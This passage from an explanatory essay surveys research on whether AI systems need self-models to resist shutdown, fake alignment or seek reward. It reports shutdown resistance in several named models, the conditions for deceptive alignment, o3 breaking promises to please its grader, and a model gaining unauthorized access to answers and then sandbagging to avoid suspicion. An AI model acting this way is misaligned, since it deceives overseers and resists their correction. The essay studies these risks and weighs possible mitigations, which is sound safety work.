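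That fits the idea that models have already learned such answers from their initial training text, but the experiment doesn't show where the answers came from. It tested single replies from small models rather than agents that could act on what they wrote. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The experiment does show that developers can unintentionally change how a model responds to shutdown, in ways that people reading the data wouldn't expect.

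### Different models, different reasons

Imitation and a self-protective disposition could both help explain resistance to shutdown, because a model could acquire the disposition by learning from stories. But resistance that depends on playing a particular character should vary with the model's name and the style of the prompt, whereas a settled disposition should persist when those change and depend mainly on what will happen to the model. Nobody has yet run the matched pairs under different names and in different styles, which would help to distinguish the two.

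The answer may also differ between models. In most episodes where Kimi K3 showed self-preservation, its private reasoning was about the people who relied on it. For gpt-oss-120b, survival was the main concern in nearly half of such episodes. Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to the goal in its prompt and often planned to hide what it was doing. Zhang and colleagues think this looks more like playing an assigned role than protecting itself.

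Developers would need to treat these cases differently. Promising to keep an agent's data and to restrict the agent instead of deleting it might make gpt-oss-120b less likely to resist shutdown, but it would do little if a model resists in order to protect a clinic's patients. In that case, developers would need to tell the model that somebody else has the notes.

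## What a self-model adds, and systems designed without one

An agent that refuses to delete a clinic's only copy of some notes has to predict that the deletion would destroy them, but it doesn't have to identify the memory holding them as its own. Some of the behaviour that most worries safety researchers, however, does seem to need a self-model.

Resisting a change of goal requires more information than resisting shutdown. To resist shutdown, Omohundro's chess robot needs only a variable for whether a certain machine is on, because a machine that is off does nothing. To resist retraining, the robot must predict what the retrained machine would do. For example, it must predict that a version of itself that also valued checkers would play less chess, which requires information about how its goals lead to its choices.

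Behaving differently in tests is a less clear case. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognize laboratory emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to pollute less during them. The software did not represent the fact that it was in a car or that regulators existed, because the engineers had done that thinking in advance. A system needs situational awareness if it has to work out for itself that it is being tested and that its score will affect what happens to it.

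Copies of a program can also cooperate without a self-model. If two copies follow the same fixed rule for choosing one of 100 lockers, they will choose the same one. But if going to the locker uses resources and is useful only when the other copy goes there too, a copy deciding whether to go needs information that the other reasons the same way. And if the copies have to search different lockers, each needs something that distinguishes it from the others, such as a number.

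In all these cases, the self-model gives a system more ways to pursue a goal it already has. Self-AIXI, for example, predicts its own choices without gaining a new final goal.

### The conditions for deceptive alignment

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a trained system might behave well only until its training was over. They called this deceptive alignment and gave three conditions for it:

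1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the next time training changes it.
2. It knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give short, accurate answers, but the chatbot learns the goal of keeping people chatting as long as possible. Training consists of 1,000 conversations, and a million real ones follow. The chatbot can add five minutes to a conversation by dragging it out. If it does this from the start, training removes the goal after about ten conversations, and the chatbot gains about 50 minutes in total. If it gives short answers until training ends and then drags out every real conversation, it gains five million minutes.

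The plan fails if any condition is missing. A chatbot that cares only about the current conversation will take its five minutes now. One that doesn't know about the training has no reason to hold back. If the training never ends, holding back gains it nothing.

This chatbot has no self-interest, because its goal is about how people spend their time. But it needs a self-model with self-location. If it knew everything about the company's training programme without realizing that its own answers were part of that programme, it would have no reason to hold back.

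Current models can often recognize when someone is testing them, as two did in nearly every episode of Zhang and colleagues' shutdown experiment. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This required predicting how someone would judge its work, but not a secret long-term goal.

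### Reward-seeking

A model that can predict how someone will judge its work may start to aim for a favorable judgment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The can-collecting robot is not a reward-seeker because its table of numbers, though shaped by rewards, doesn't represent a grader.

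A model that wants a high grade as an end in itself has self-interest, because its goal concerns the score of its own work. A model can also want high grades as a means to something else, as the chatbot that waits for its training to end does. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, so a model can meet it without having self-interest.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader acts like one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behavior. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing a model's beliefs. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implies the reverse. They then give both copies the same task. The more the copies' behavior differs in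 the direction of what each believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognize the setup as a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. It might have done so because it cared about the user, or because it thought the test rewarded this.

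The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it would be honest and can finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
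|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise in nearly 87% of cases before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie for a grade. But it nearly stopped lying once it believed that the grader valued honesty. The early version became much more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discuss promises and honesty at length.

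The coding experiments are evidence against the possibility that a late version is simply more easily swayed by documents of any kind. Højmark and colleagues gave the models false beliefs about trivial matters of style, such as whether users or the grader prefer one way of writing a loop, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed little.

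They also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in this version.

In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final action aimed to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42%. In one transcript, picked as a vivid example, a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model chooses the even number.

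These experiments don't test whether a model cares about *its own* grade. The coffee robot example suggests testing this by letting the model raise another system's grade by lowering its own. A model whose only goal is that good grades be given would be indifferent to which system got the high grade, while a self-interested model would favor its own.

Seeking reward also differs from seeking survival. A model that seeks only a high grade on its current task has no reason to resist a shutdown that comes after the grading. Højmark and colleagues are more worried about what it will do when nobody is grading it, since its good behaviour depended on the grader. Further training may not help, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct.

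The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

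### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

One possible explanation is that some training is more varied. If a model trains for 100,000 episodes on a single game, a trick that works in that game can earn rewards in every episode, and so can the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If those episodes are split evenly across 1,000 games, a trick that works in only one game can earn rewards in just 100 episodes, while the general habit can still earn them in all 100,000.

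*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. In the model, a system that is very unlikely to reason about reward at the start of training can end up doing so predominantly if there is enough variety. Multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general theory of why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning, much like Price's equation for traits in a population. The paper also measures the training pressures behind each change. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

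Seeking reward is only one of the strategies that work across almost all training tasks. So do careful reading of the instructions and a sincere wish to do what the user wants. Varied training favours all three over narrow tricks, so which one a model learns depends on how easy each is to learn and on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Developers usually add variety to make models behave well in new situations, but they can't take it as reassurance that models will, because it also favours seeking reward.

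### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

If deceptive alignment and reward-seeking depend on a self-model, developers might be able to avoid them by leaving the self-model out. Byrnes proposed this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he defines a self-unaware system as one whose world model gives no special status to the system, any part of it or its effects.

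Such a system could still know facts about itself. Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and reads in the news that an AI project is using that supercomputer. It can learn all about the project but will never conclude "that project is me". It may have a third-person self-model, but it lacks self-location.

The oracle learns by predicting hidden parts of a huge dataset, such as everything on the internet. Its world model doesn't include the fact that it has users or gives answers, so users can't ask it for help in the ordinary way. Instead, a separate program searches the world model for the least improbable scenario in which, say, someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The scenario might describe a scientist who combines two existing treatments, and people could then try that combination.

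Byrnes thought this system could not manipulate people or act to preserve itself. To manipulate people, it would have to choose an answer based on how it would affect them, but it has no information that its calculations affect anything. It also has no information that its predictions depend on the supercomputer, so it would have no reason to protect the computer.

Other problems would remain. The most likely scenario in which "cancer is cured" might be one where a plague kills everybody, or the description of a treatment might leave out a fatal side effect. Byrnes suggests asking follow-up questions, such as how the treatment affects lifespan. He thinks people could trust that the answers weren't manipulative, though they might still contain mistakes.

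Repeated use is harder to manage. Once the cure is famous, the oracle's data will include reports about "the oracle in Mexico", which is the same system. If someone then asks how Alzheimer's disease might be cured, the oracle could predict that scientists will consult the oracle in Mexico, and it would have to predict the answer they get. If it wrongly modeled the oracle in Mexico as manipulative, it might give a manipulative answer because it predicts that the oracle in Mexico would give one. Byrnes considers this very unlikely, but he recommends asking only about scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

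### Whether a good predictor can avoid modelling itself

A commenter accepts that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but doubts that anyone can build one. A system can often predict the world better if it models itself as something that affects the world, so training it to predict as well as possible favors such a self-model. The commenter says nobody knows how to prevent this or tell in advance whether it will happen.

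One of Byrnes's own examples illustrates the difficulty. He imagined a computer with unlimited power that finds the simplest program able to predict all the data on the internet. He first claimed that the resulting world model would obviously not contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer". After the exchange, he added a correction saying that the computer only chooses the predictive program, and that whether the chosen program is self-unaware is "not so obvious". The same distinction applies to gradient descent and the networks it trains.

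Byrnes replied that a system can link its decisions to the world only if it knows what it is doing and what follows from that. It must know, for example, that it has just written a 0 to some location in memory. Engineers can't easily hide the consequences, which may be widely reported in the news, but he hoped they could keep records of the system's internal activity out of its world model.

Another commenter doubts that hiding information works well even in easier cases. Staff at an advertising company where the commenter used to work removed enough personal details from customer data to satisfy European law, but later found they could still narrow down any customer's identity to within three people. A system that predicts well is good at this kind of inference, and the clues to its own identity would include every document that describes how people build such systems.

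Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes (2021) decided that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He now thought the important question was whether any step in a calculation happens because of its expected effects outside the calculation. A harmless predictor would go through the same steps for the same reasons if it ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. By this test, a self-model can be harmless, because a system could receive a record of its own internal activity and learn to predict that activity without ever trying to change it.

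He also thinks the training method matters. Certain patterns of memory access can flip bits in neighbouring memory cells. Suppose a predictor happened to produce a pattern that changed the stored answer to match its guess. Learning by trial and error would reinforce this behaviour because it raised the score. Standard gradient descent would be as likely to remove it as to keep it, because it calculates only how the parameters affect the output through the intended calculation, not through accidental effects on the hardware.

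In the discussion under the post, a commenter objects that a system could plan about the outside world even if training never rewarded such planning. The planning might be a by-product of abilities that prediction does require, such as modelling the world and comparing strategies. Byrnes thinks a predictor without this kind of planning would be simpler and just as accurate, so training should favour it, but he isn't certain. He notes, in support of the objection, that some people take the idea that we live in a computer simulation seriously enough to try to influence whoever runs it, although nothing in human evolution rewarded that.

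### Selfless agents and "no-self" training

Language models were trained on a lot of text about language models, so they can no longer be kept ignorant of what they are. A December 2023 proposal for "selfless agents" instead filters the model's thoughts. A second call to the same model checks whether each thought refers to the system itself. If it does, the program discards the thought and has the model generate another.

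Checking the agent's thoughts for self-references would miss a thought such as "prevent internet outages", which might protect the agent without mentioning it. The agent therefore has to explain every action, and the program checks the explanation too. The program also keeps a permanent memory, which it searches after each action, and shuts the agent down if it finds a self-reference there. If each check misses one self-reference in ten, and the misses are independent, only one in 100,000 will get past five checks. But a model that rereads a sentence it has already misjudged is likely to misjudge it again.

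The larger weakness is that an agent can protect itself for reasons that have nothing to do with itself. "Keep server 14 running, because the nightly backup depends on it" is an honest explanation with no self-reference, even if the agent runs on server 14. The coffee robot would protect a lift for the same kind of reason. The proposal acknowledges several other limits:

- Two agents could each have the task of protecting the other, and neither would ever think about itself.
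- An opponent could destroy an agent by telling it what it is.
- The filter doesn't stop an agent from seeking power for the sake of its task.
- Agents that control cars or appliances often need to think about themselves.

*No-self as an alignment target* proposes changing what a model believes about itself. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the post would add "no-self", named after the Buddhist teaching that there is no lasting self. A model that regards itself as ending with each reply, and still ends its replies when it should, would not resist shutdown. A benchmark could use prompts that strongly encourage a model to think of itself as a lasting individual, and measure how much it writes before stopping. The post suggests testing agents with long-term memory in particular, since a chatbot that forgets each conversation is already impermanent.

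This approach keeps the self-model but gives the model a particular view of itself, much as Anthropic's fictional stories about well-behaved AIs did. There is some evidence that such views matter. Migliarini and colleagues found that models became less biased against being replaced when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the current model.

But a commenter points out that lacking a self doesn't rule out resistance, since someone who doesn't mind dying may still resist if they have aims. Believing in impermanence would not have made the clinic's only notes less important to the agents that held them. Another commenter worries that training a model to reflect on having no self could make it think about itself more.

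### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world rather than act in it. It is designed to have no lasting goals and no built-in situational awareness. One part generates theories that could account for the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, and gives its answers as probabilities.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for less trustworthy systems. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to a theory that a new chemical process has a 0.1% chance of causing an explosion, and a 5% probability to a theory that the chance is 10%. The weighted average is about 0.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the process. A more cautious guardrail could use the estimate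 from the worst theory that is still plausible, and would block the process.

The guardrail doesn't need a self-model to make this calculation, but its safety depends on how people use it. Anyone who repeatedly asks which action would best achieve some aim and then carries out the answers has turned a question-answering system into part of an agent. The guardrail's decisions also affect what it can learn. If it blocks all processes of a certain kind, it will never get data showing that they were safe.

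### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the world without any information about itself. Byrnes describes a system that learns to predict share prices while people secretly watch its predictions and trade on them. They buy when it predicts a rise but do nothing when it predicts a fall.

Suppose there are 100 shares, each with an even chance of rising in any week. The system happens to expect a rise for 50 and a fall for the other 50. The traders buy the first 50, so each of those now has a 90% chance of rising. By the end of the week, about 45 of them have risen, compared with 25 of the others. The system learns that it was right about the first group and moves its forecasts for the second group towards even odds. Small random changes then tip some of those forecasts towards a rise. The traders buy those shares too, which pushes up their prices and reinforces the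 new forecasts.

In the first week, the system is right about 70% of the time. Eventually it predicts a rise for almost every share and is right about 90% of the time, although it has no more information about the companies than before. It needs only an estimate for each share, with no information about itself, the traders or the fact that anyone sees its forecasts.

Byrnes gives three ways to prevent this. People can wait until the system has stopped learning before they look at its forecasts. They can look, but avoid acting in ways that affect its future data. Or they can tell the system what they saw and did, so it learns that the shares rose because traders bought them. This last remedy gives the system information about its own effects, which the self-unaware oracle was supposed to lack.

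Forecasts can also feed on themselves when a system knows that forecasts influence people but not that it is the one making them. John Maxwell explains how in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). Suppose 10% of a bank's customers would withdraw their money this month if nobody published a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast frightens another 0.8% of customers into withdrawing, so that

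$$\text{actual withdrawals} = 10 + 0.8 \times \text{forecast}$$

If the system forecasts 10%, the formula gives 18%. The system then reads about that forecast, accounts for people's reaction and forecasts 18%, but now the formula gives 24.4%. Its next forecasts are 24.4% and 29.5%, and they keep rising towards 50%, the only accurate forecast. By then, the forecast itself has caused most of the withdrawals.

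Maxwell points out that two predictors could do this together even if neither had information about itself, as long as each learned the other's forecast. A single predictor could also go directly to 50% if it believed that some well-known forecaster was always right and searched for a consistent account of events. He concedes that this search wouldn't always succeed.

His remedy is to ask what would happen if everyone ignored all such forecasts. In the bank example, the answer is 10%. People can then ask separately what would happen if they took a particular action. This works only if the system has learned what the world looks like without forecasts, which becomes harder as more of its data comes from a world full of them.

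None of this is manipulation, because the predictor isn't choosing forecasts for their effects. But in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes describes how a predictor placed in an interactive setting may build those interactions into its world model and start to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

### Which harms would remain

Leaving out the self-model would help most against plans that depend on a system knowing its own situation. It would do little about harm that comes from the system's goal or from how people use it.

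| Harm | Would leaving out the self-model prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gives short answers until training ends, then drags out every conversation | Yes, because it would have no reason to wait |
| A model breaks a promise to please its grader | Probably, although a rule such as "work of this kind gets high marks" might be enough |
| A robot disables its own off switch | Only if its world model also leaves out whether that machine is on |
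| An agent switches off a freezer full of vaccines to cut a hospital's electricity bill | No, because the fault is in the goal |
| A published forecast causes a bank run | No, and information about its own effects might help the system avoid it |
| Someone uses an oracle to design a weapon | No, because the harmful aim is the user's |

Even a system with hardly any information about its surroundings can do damage. One commenter on Byrnes's proposal recalls a program that won a contest by allocating so much memory that the competing programs on the same computer had none left. It had no information showing that other programs were running or that it was competing with them.

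Leaving out the self-model also makes some systems less safe. A warehouse robot that doesn't model its own wiring will drive onto the wet ramp. A system that can't recognize its own past forecasts can't warn people that its data is contaminated. Process 4103 could obey the order to stop because it could look up its own number. A shutdown-seeking AI would also have to know which machine to have switched off.
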